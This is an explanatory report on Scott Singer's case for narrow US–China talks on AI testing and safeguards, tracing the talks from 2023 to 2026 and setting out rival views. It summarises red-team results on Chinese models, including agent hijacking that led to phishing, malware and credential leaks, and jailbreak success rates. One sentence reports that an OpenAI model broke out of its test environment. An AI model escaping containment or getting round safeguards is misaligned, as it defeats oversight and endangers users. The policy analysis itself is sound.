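# Scott Singer's case for US–China dialogue and cooperation on AI risk

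## Scott Singer and the US–China talks on AI since 2023

Scott Singer is a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, who studies how the United States and China govern artificial intelligence. He argues that the two governments should hold narrow, technical talks on the most extreme risks of AI while they continue to compete. By these he means catastrophic harms, such as AI systems that help someone make a pathogen, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. He opposes easing US export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese safety promises, and he doesn't want a general détente in AI.

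The US and China already hold official talks of roughly this kind, though they are limited. Since November 2023 their presidents have discussed AI in at least five meetings, and their officials have held at least two rounds of talks on it, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. These discussions have not produced a treaty.

Singer is a fellow in technology and international affairs at the Carnegie Endowment, where he co-directs the China AI Initiative. He co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group, and was a writer on the second International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He was also lead writer of the California state report that informed SB 53, the first US law on the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to his Carnegie profile, *Scott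 Singer*, he also convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. This work gives him first-hand knowledge of what Chinese experts will discuss and also a professional stake in the case for dialogue.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, and they are the only kind in which participants can commit a state to anything. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. Track II talks (Carnegie writes "Track 2"), the kind Singer convenes, include no serving officials.

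The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two of its American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, both former US officials, explained how it works in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. The participants are former officials and independent experts, with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua as Edelman's Chinese counterpart. They look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. Because none of them speaks for a government, both governments can deny any connection with the results, and either can pick up an idea or drop it. Edelman added that the participants also have more time than serving officials, who can't spend a hundred hours on one question or write a fifty-page study of it.

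Edelman says both countries worry about AI capabilities reaching terrorists and other non-state actors, above all for biological weapons and hacking. That is useful for an official to know before a negotiation, but a Track II group can't negotiate, and Edelman conceded that it can never claim more access than a Track I channel has. The group also depends on the general state of US–China relations, which its participants don't control. Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden step forward. Both men are describing their own project, and in the podcast they name no government decision that came out of it.

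### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The official record starts in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and affirmed that government experts from the two countries needed to meet about the risks of advanced AI systems. This committed the two sides to a meeting at most.

The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House listed the delegations in its summary:

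- **United States:** Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.
- **China:** officials came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

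Neither list includes a defence ministry. In one day of talks, the two delegations compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. The Americans also spoke about AI for sustainable development, building a global consensus on trustworthy systems, and misuse of AI "including by the PRC". The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and affirmed the need for open lines of communication, but its summary contains no agreement and no date for a second round.

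Hass was much harsher two years later. He called the attempt "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, saying the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting should achieve. He doesn't claim to have been in the room, so this is an informed outsider's judgement, but it fits the White House's own summary. Singer also explains the failure, and his explanation is part of his case for narrower talks.

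In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific agreement on AI that the two governments reached during the Biden years. It was a political statement with no legal force, and it gave neither government a way to check that the other complies. It covers only the decision to use the weapons and leaves open what AI may do elsewhere in a nuclear force, such as in early warning or communications.

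It is hard to tell how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear agreement in Lima. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an article in a newsletter on Chinese AI safety policy, credits the talks with producing the agreement. But the White House's summary of the talks doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and the presidents had other channels for reaching such an agreement. The same article reports that the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

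### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up a dialogue on it between the two governments. Neither government published terms for the talks, and the Chinese announcement did not specify their scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described talks on "AI protocols" that would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had used broader language, calling for a "race to the top" on safety. The two governments had brought mismatched agendas to their earlier meeting in Geneva, and there was some risk that they would do so again.

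*China-US launch AI dialogue* also collected what Chinese scholars wanted from the new talks. Their views aren't official policy, but they are fairly concrete:

- Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar from the Brookings dialogue, considered a sweeping framework unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges on evaluation (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), exercises on AI-related risks, and a way to communicate about incidents. One of her worries was that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.
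- Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on Lima, by bringing in other nuclear powers such as Russia, France and Britain and by working out more detailed controls. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepted exchanges on incident reports and testing methods, provided that they were reciprocal. China, she wrote, would not submit to compliance rules that the United States had defined alone.

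Bessent said that talks might begin within four to eight weeks. The first round on record came about eighteen weeks after the summit.

### Washington, September 2026

That round took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a meeting about trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side together with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Diplomats and technology officials had led the Geneva talks, but officials who negotiate tariffs led this round.

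In New York, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and China gave no immediate answer, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Xi then came to Washington for a three-day state visit. Late on Friday 25 September the White House published a fact sheet of results, and China's State Council released its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They agree on the substance:

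- The two countries establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of the technology.
- They agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents.
- A next exchange follows, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and says that both leaders agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The American name is a new label for AI, so it doesn't limit the talks to future machines far beyond human ability.

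These are parallel announcements by two governments, so they are firmer than one official's recollection but much weaker than a signed agreement. They commit the two sides to talk and to set up a channel, but give almost no detail about what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other.

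Each government also said what it would not accept or give up for the sake of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

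Two days later, Jeffrey Prescott (2026), a colleague of Singer's at Carnegie, called the summit a failure. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, he argued that the leaders and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action". Trump had invited the heads of AI companies to a state dinner with Xi in the same week that OpenAI disclosed it had paused training its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment. Prescott wanted the two countries to reach some understanding on keeping AI under human control, even one they carried out in parallel. He noted that Trump had told the United Nations on 22 September that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and had said after meeting Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

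Prescott doesn't deny that Trump's team announced a dialogue and a hotline, but he complains that the presidents' meeting added no detail and that the hotline might amount to Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier agreeing to pick up their phones. The published texts mostly support him, since they don't define what counts as an incident or describe a procedure. One of his points was out of date. He cited a press report that China had not explicitly signed on to the hotline, but by 26 September both governments had confirmed the agreement to create it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) is milder, reporting that the summit brought no major breakthrough but set up working groups that analysts thought could keep disputes from escalating. The disagreement is almost entirely about how much an agreement to keep talking is worth, rather than what the two sides announced.

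### Shenzhen and the November exchange

In November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit group, that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Bessent also expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Eight weeks after the Washington talks, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel.

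Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Those are the only remarks on AI in China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but didn't say what they were. It added that the US had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

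The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, this would extend the Lima agreement from the use of nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. But it is one side's spoken account, and Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention it. The agreement he described is also not binding, and "involve" could mean anything from a commander making the decision to an operator watching a screen.

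The dialogue has met at least once if the New York session counts, and the phrase "next exchange" in the September texts suggests that it does. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. The presidents discussed AI two days later, but Xinhua's account mentions no session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, and it remains unclear whether officials held one there or anywhere else that month.

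## Singer's case: narrow talks on testing and safeguards

Singer set out his argument in two articles in the spring of 2026. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an April article for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, worked out what the two countries could discuss without helping each other compete. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a short Carnegie commentary of 13 May, urged the two presidents to start that discussion at the Beijing summit. Put together, the argument runs like this:

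1. A person can misuse an AI model anywhere, whether an American or a Chinese company built it.
2. Each government therefore has a selfish interest in the safety of the other country's models.
3. Neither country yet tests its models well enough, or has good enough safeguards (technical measures, such as content filters, that limit harmful use). Both have something to learn.
4. Experts can discuss how to look for dangers without revealing what they find or how their models work.
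5. So the two governments can hold useful talks on testing and safeguards while they go on competing, and neither has to make a concession on anything else.

Narrow talks are appealing largely because they don't require trust or goodwill. They do require China to have expertise to contribute, and Knight and Singer say it lacks America's technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks because its regulators and companies have concentrated on politically sensitive content. They want Beijing to invest more, since the value of cooperation depends on the expertise of both sides. At first, then, most of the know-how would probably flow from the United States to China. That exchange would be less even than the phrase "shared interest" suggests, but it could still benefit Washington if it led to safer Chinese models.

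### The figures on DeepSeek

To show why Americans should care about Chinese safeguards, Knight and Singer cite two figures on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They write that it accepts malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading US models do, and that standard jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) draw harmful responses from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American systems.

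Both figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

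The first figure measures something narrower than Knight and Singer's wording suggests. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, by giving them instructions that derail the task. Agents running on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. Hijacking mostly endangers the person using the agent, and the figure doesn't measure how often the model helps a user who wants to do harm.

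The 94% figure is closer to the misuse that worries Knight and Singer, because it measures how often R1-0528 answered overtly malicious requests when CAISI applied a common jailbreak. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the figure doesn't come from an unusually bad one. But CAISI had a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the evaluation as evidence that "American AI dominates".

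The larger problem is age. The figures were six months old when the article came out, and testers have since examined several newer Chinese models:

- **Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.** CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the company Moonshot AI, appeared in December 2025, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. They cover capabilities but report no hijacking or jailbreak results, so they don't update the R1-0528 figures.
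- **GLM-5.2.** CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does include such tests, and the results are mixed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on this model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. It also refused most overtly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without an openly malicious framing, and it answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than US models.
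- **Kimi K3.** UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, examined this Moonshot model together in July 2026. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.
- **GLM-5.3.** Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past this model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

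These tests differ too much to show a trend from 94% to the present. The 94% figure doesn't describe Chinese models today, because GLM-5.2 resists crude attacks fairly well. Knight and Singer's broader claim that Chinese safeguards are weaker than American ones still holds, especially for hacking and biology.

The comparison with American models also depends on how companies release their models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI tested it without extra filters, as such a person might run it, but tested the American models with their developers' filters. It also warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals entirely. Tests that rely only on clever prompts therefore underestimate how easily people can misuse such a model.

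Later evidence supports Singer's forecast about Chinese capabilities. He wrote in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably have comparable abilities soon. Britain's AISI later estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from early to mid-2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Fasano and colleagues put it in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview for building complete exploits without human help.

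### What to share and what to withhold

Knight and Singer's central rule is to share methods for finding dangers and keep the findings secret. They apply it to three kinds of work: red-teaming, in which a group tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses; wet-lab proxy studies, which measure whether AI helps people with real or simulated laboratory work; and safeguards, which developers add once they know what can go wrong. The table combines the April article with Singer's commentary, which repeats the limits on red-teaming and on biological knowledge.

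| Area | Share | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | How to structure a team and set up its experiments; how to cover more threats, for example by using other AI models as testers; how to probe models that write code or browse the internet by themselves | The specific tactics that make a model misbehave or disclose sensitive data |
| Laboratory studies of biological risk | Security protocols for the laboratory; the use of harmless experiments in place of dangerous ones | The methods experts use to get help from a model; the biological or chemical knowledge that would make a model dangerous |
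| Safeguards | General approaches to content filters, limits on what a model can execute, and usage restrictions | Anything that requires access to a model's inner workings or exposes how its developers built it |

The laboratory study best shows how this would work. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model would help an amateur do dangerous biology. Researchers bring people with different levels of expertise into a controlled biosafety facility and give them a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. To measure the model's help, they test whether people with AI assistance work faster or more accurately than they could from published literature alone.

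Under Knight and Singer's rule, an American team could explain to a Chinese team how it secured the facility and why it used a stand-in. The American team wouldn't describe which questions drew the most useful answers from the model, or the point at which the model's knowledge becomes unsafe.

This division is sensible but not clear-cut. To choose a good stand-in, scientists have to know which parts of the dangerous work are difficult, and fully explaining their choice could reveal some of that. If they explain very little, the other side learns less about how to run a useful study. Somebody would have to decide how much to explain in each case, which is one reason Singer wants the US government to work closely with AI companies on what it discloses.

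Some of the material that is safest to share is also becoming public. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", the usual term for the extra ability that a model gives its user. Publication makes it hard to argue that general testing methods are too sensitive to discuss with China. Private talks therefore have to offer more than the guide does, such as a chance to ask questions and hear what the Chinese side does.

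I think the rule has a bigger gap on safeguards.

Knight and Singer limit discussion to external tools, such as filters, because these reveal little about how a company builds its models. But a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave these tools out. Knight and Singer acknowledge that open models are a problem, and they cite a Chinese government framework of September 2025, which warns that such models make misuse easier to spread. Yet the measures that might still work after a download, such as training a model without certain dangerous knowledge, are mostly internal ones, which they would exclude from the talks. Talks on filters could still improve the apps and online services that most people use, but they would do much less to stop a determined attacker with a downloaded model.

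Singer would begin with testing, which suits the state of the field, since he describes the tests in both countries as new, technically complex and mostly unstandardised. Safeguards are also immature. Knight and Singer say that they fail against sophisticated attacks while blocking legitimate requests from cybersecurity and biodefence researchers. Both countries would benefit from better ways to tell legitimate requests from malicious ones, and a company would lose little by discussing the general problem.

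### Geneva and the choice of people

According to Singer, the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its chip controls. Knight and Singer give the same explanation, describing one side as focused on technical risk and the other on political risk.

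They don't name a participant or cite a source for this. Hass, the former US official in the Brookings dialogue, also says the two sides came with different agendas, so that part of their account is fairly credible. The published delegation lists show a less clear split in expertise, since a State Department envoy helped lead the American team and the Chinese team included officials from the science and industry ministries. We can't tell from job titles what each delegate knew, but the evidence for a mismatch of aims is stronger than the evidence for a mismatch of expertise.

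Singer's remedies are mainly about who takes part:

- **Experts close to government.** Knight and Singer suggest people from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that includes Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Such people understand the technology and have access to officials, so they could give the official talks a common vocabulary.
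- **AI companies as advisers.** In his own commentary Singer wants frontier developers to help the US government avoid giving away intellectual property or security information. He adds that officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind.
- **Britain as a go-between.** Knight and Singer think that Britain could use its AI Security Institute to discuss risk management with each superpower, particularly when relations between the two are bad.

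The first of these looks the most useful, because it addresses the problem of officials who can't follow a technical discussion. Company advice is harder to manage. American developers know the most about their own models, but they also compete with the Chinese companies whose safety they would be discussing. Britain's institute showed in the Kimi K3 evaluation that it can test an advanced Chinese model, but it did that work jointly with the US government, and Beijing may doubt that such a close American partner is neutral.

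Knight and Singer also want the conversation not to depend on the state of US–China relations. That will be difficult if the participants need access to people in power. So far the governments have done the opposite, with trade negotiators leading the New York round in September 2026. But they did keep chip controls out of the discussion. Singer thought that including them was one of the mistakes made in Geneva.

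### No chips for safety

Singer says the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Such a deal would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. He also rejects a grand bargain that would lead to a broad détente in AI competition, calling it "neither realistic nor desirable".

Singer gives both judgements in two sentences and doesn't defend them, but a defence follows from the rest of his argument. If China has its own reasons to prevent AI-assisted attacks, Washington shouldn't have to offer chips in return. The trade would also favour China, which could use the chips at once, while the United States would struggle to check that China was keeping its promises. Singer made a related point about verification in September, though he was discussing a slowdown in AI development and didn't connect it to chips.

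This reasoning depends on how worried Beijing really is. Singer thinks things have changed since 2024. His main example is that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, with results that co-founder Jack Clark of Anthropic called similar to Anthropic's. Knight and Singer are more guarded, writing that talk of AI risk is still more common in China than concrete policy. If Beijing cares only mildly about these risks but a lot about chips, it might join the talks mainly to reopen discussion of export controls, as Singer believes it did in Geneva.

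Some recent evidence supports Singer's case. The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, and Xi still called there for closer coordination on AI security risks. Beijing is apparently willing to talk without getting chips in return. But talking requires little of Beijing, and nobody has yet seen whether it would accept burdensome safety measures on the same terms.

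### Three analogies

Knight and Singer support their case with three comparisons. During the Cold War, they write, American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This is the closest match to their proposal because each superpower was safer if the other kept control of its arsenal.

The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to the technology itself. Some methods for testing an AI model can also help a developer improve it, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Knight and Singer accept this, so they would keep specific red-team tactics secret. Only a few governments have nuclear weapons, but once a company has published an open-weight model, no government can put safeguards on every copy.

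The second comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers while following shared safety standards. It shows that competitors can have common rules. But the two manufacturers work under strong regulators in friendly jurisdictions, and those regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. No authority has comparable power over both American and Chinese AI companies. Aviation standards also draw on decades of crash investigations, while Singer himself says that AI testing is at an early stage and that models, unlike cars, keep changing after release.

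The third case is from China, where the scientist He Jiankui revealed in 2018 that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies, hoping to protect them from HIV. According to Knight and Singer, the Chinese government first praised the work, then punished him after a backlash from scientists worldwide. International bodies encouraged China to develop bioethical standards, and a bipartisan group of US senators introduced a resolution calling for cooperation. China later outlawed unauthorised editing of the human germline (the cells that pass genes to offspring), required central approval for research on human gene editing, and set up a national ethics committee.

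The gene-editing case is decent evidence that Beijing will tighten its rules on a frontier technology and bring them close to foreign ones, but it is poor evidence that dialogue helps. Knight and Singer don't show that foreign encouragement caused the reforms, and the scandal alone might have been enough. They also say only that the rules match those of Europe and North America "at least on paper". China gave up little by banning edited babies, whereas it treats AI as central to its economy and its competition with the United States. The case suggests that Beijing acts after something goes wrong at home, which would be too late if the first serious AI accident could be a catastrophe.

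### The September debate on slowing down

In April, Knight and Singer told American readers that a prudent strategy for reducing risk "does not mean slowing down innovation". Five months later, the leaders of several AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and oversight can catch up. Singer discussed the proposal with his Carnegie colleague Anton Leicht on 15 September in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

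Singer said frontier companies recognised that a slowdown was in their "enlightened self-interest", because they would learn more about the technology and its risks before going further. He left open whether China would gain ground in the meantime or face similar trade-offs. The April article was about talks and testing rather than the speed of development, so his remarks don't flatly contradict it. He was describing the companies' reasoning, and did not call for governments to impose a slowdown. Still, the April assurance now looks too simple, because if the companies themselves think that safety requires more time, reducing risk may well slow innovation, at least for a while.

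Pacing also requires a way to check who is complying. Leicht suggested that the most obvious mechanism was independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to internal models and records. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development. Singer considered verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but he said that the science of verification was "nascent" and that it wasn't clear what was technically possible. He still wanted more investment in it.

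Pacing requires much more information about the other country than the talks that Singer proposed in the spring. Two countries can compare testing methods while keeping their results secret. But a country that slows down because its rival has promised to do the same needs evidence of what the rival is doing, and some of that evidence may be in the internal systems that Knight and Singer would keep off limits.

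Beijing has so far refused. China's foreign ministry dismissed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering". Singer attributed this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economic development. He thought the refusal probably reflected geopolitics and wasn't permanent, and that it might change as Chinese companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

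Two of his Carnegie colleagues, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), later found some support for the first half of that judgement. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, they reported in November that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but hadn't rejected it. Official pushback continued.

The second half, that evidence of danger will change Chinese minds, is more doubtful. Z.ai already has reason to know what its models can do. When it introduced GLM-5.3 in August, it said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It still released the model's weights. Axios described Chinese labs as pressing ahead with models tuned for cyber tasks while some American labs delayed releases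 over security risks. A company can treat a model's hacking skill as a selling point, particularly when the same skill helps defenders, so the change Singer expects may require an actual disaster.

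## Other positions: less engagement, parallel work or a wider agreement

Nearly everyone who has published a rival proposal also wants the United States and China to keep talking. These writers disagree about how much technical detail officials should discuss and whether the talks should ever lead to commitments.

### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, supports a dialogue but opposes any formal agreement that might result. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, bases its case on two treaties that failed in different ways.

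The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The limits held for about a decade. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, and then built without restriction. By then the other navies had planned their fleets around the treaty's rules. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while other countries complied.

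R Street thinks an AI treaty could fail in either of these ways. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but AI has no equivalent. The number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it. A side that complied would slow down and lose ground to one that cheated. R Street prefers the precedent of the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, which helped the two governments communicate in a crisis without limiting either one's weapons. It also objects to the Treasury leading the American side, because it fears that finance ministries will negotiate binding commitments to have something to announce.

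Little of this conflicts with Singer's proposal for talks on testing and safeguards. But Singer also thinks AI needs baseline standards for testing before release, and R Street would presumably oppose writing such standards into a treaty.

Gordon Chang, a longstanding critic of the Chinese government, opposed any AI agreement with Beijing. Writing for the Gatestone Institute after Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023, he accepted that nobody should let machines launch nuclear weapons, citing Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 ignored a false alarm of five American missiles because of "a funny feeling in my gut". But Chang thought a promise to keep humans in charge would be unenforceable, since no nuclear power would let foreigners read its code or stay at its facilities to check every update. He also thought the United States might give up the advantages of AI in aiming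 conventional weapons. He believed China was behind and wanted an agreement so it could catch up, and he called its offer to talk a "trap". A year later, in Lima, Biden and Xi made roughly this promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

Singer starts from the premise that the United States and China share an interest in preventing the misuse of AI. Chang assumes that whatever China wants is almost certainly bad for the United States, which would leave the two countries with nothing to discuss.

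Distrust of Beijing doesn't follow party lines. Semafor collected senators' views on the planned dialogue in May 2026. Democrat Richard Blumenthal feared it would lead to intellectual property theft, while Republican James Lankford supported it.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire proposes that the United States talk now and negotiate later, from a stronger position. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. He believes that Beijing worries much more about falling behind than about terrorists with AI models. In May 2026 he put China eight months behind the United States. He argues that Chinese leaders won't accept meaningful limits as long as they hope to close that gap, and that nobody could verify an agreement even if they did.

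His remedy is "maximum pressure". He estimates that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so closing the loopholes in export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing would then have a reason to want limits that also applied to the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

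McGuire, who has also worked on arms control with Russia, compares this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons before the crisis, he writes, but within a year they agreed on a hotline and a limited test ban. China's leaders have never been through anything similar. McGuire would rather change their calculation with export controls than wait for an AI disaster to do it.

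McGuire and Singer want much the same narrow agenda, one that excludes chips. But Singer thinks Beijing's growing concern about extreme risks already makes a useful exchange possible, while McGuire expects the talks to do little more than build relationships until the American lead has grown.

### Engage, but avoid technical matters

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary from the research organisation RAND, favours contact with Chinese experts but recommends steering it away from technical work. It relies on the same Cold War episode that Knight and Singer later used to support technical talks.

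The United States shared the permissive action link, a lock against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. RAND credits the success partly to earlier contact between the two countries. Circumstances tended to favour sharing the locks with China and Pakistan too, but the lack of prior engagement hindered this. RAND concludes that American specialists should get to know their Chinese counterparts now, even in meetings that produce little, so that they can cooperate later if Washington wants to.

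American officials also hesitated over Pakistan because they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness, which could increase the danger overall. RAND sees a similar problem with AI, where better safety measures ("seatbelts and brakes") could help Chinese organisations move faster. The Chinese military might start to rely on systems that were somewhat safer but still unreliable, and one of them might set off a crisis.

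Some safety techniques also raise capability directly:

- **Training on human ratings.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A developer can use it to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as values that Americans would support.
- **Tests of hacking skill.** A developer can reuse a test that measures whether a model helps with cyberattacks to train the model to be better at them.
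- **Interpretability research.** Scientists study the inner workings of models partly to provide evidence that they are safe. In a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

RAND concedes that China's researchers will probably find most of the same techniques eventually. It still thinks a lead of a few months could be valuable, particularly if AI progress at the leading companies speeds up.

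So it would have the two sides discuss risk-management protocols, the levels of capability that should cause alarm, and how to run a safety institute. RAND adds that Americans could learn from China's experience with such measures, for example incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while US policymakers were still discussing how such a system might work.

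RAND disagrees directly with Singer, who puts testing first on the agenda. For something like the hacking test, he would discuss how to set it up but withhold the tactics it uses. RAND considers it safer to leave such tests out.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative with Singer, takes the position closest to Singer's. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published in July, that the most important decisions will come from within each country. He says Washington and Beijing will each act on AI risks when they think their own security requires it, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel" and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

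Contact between the two countries should first of all make both of them better at safety. Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it, but he weighs the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He gives the illustrative example of a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If direct technical exchange looked too risky, officials could discuss general approaches to testing instead.

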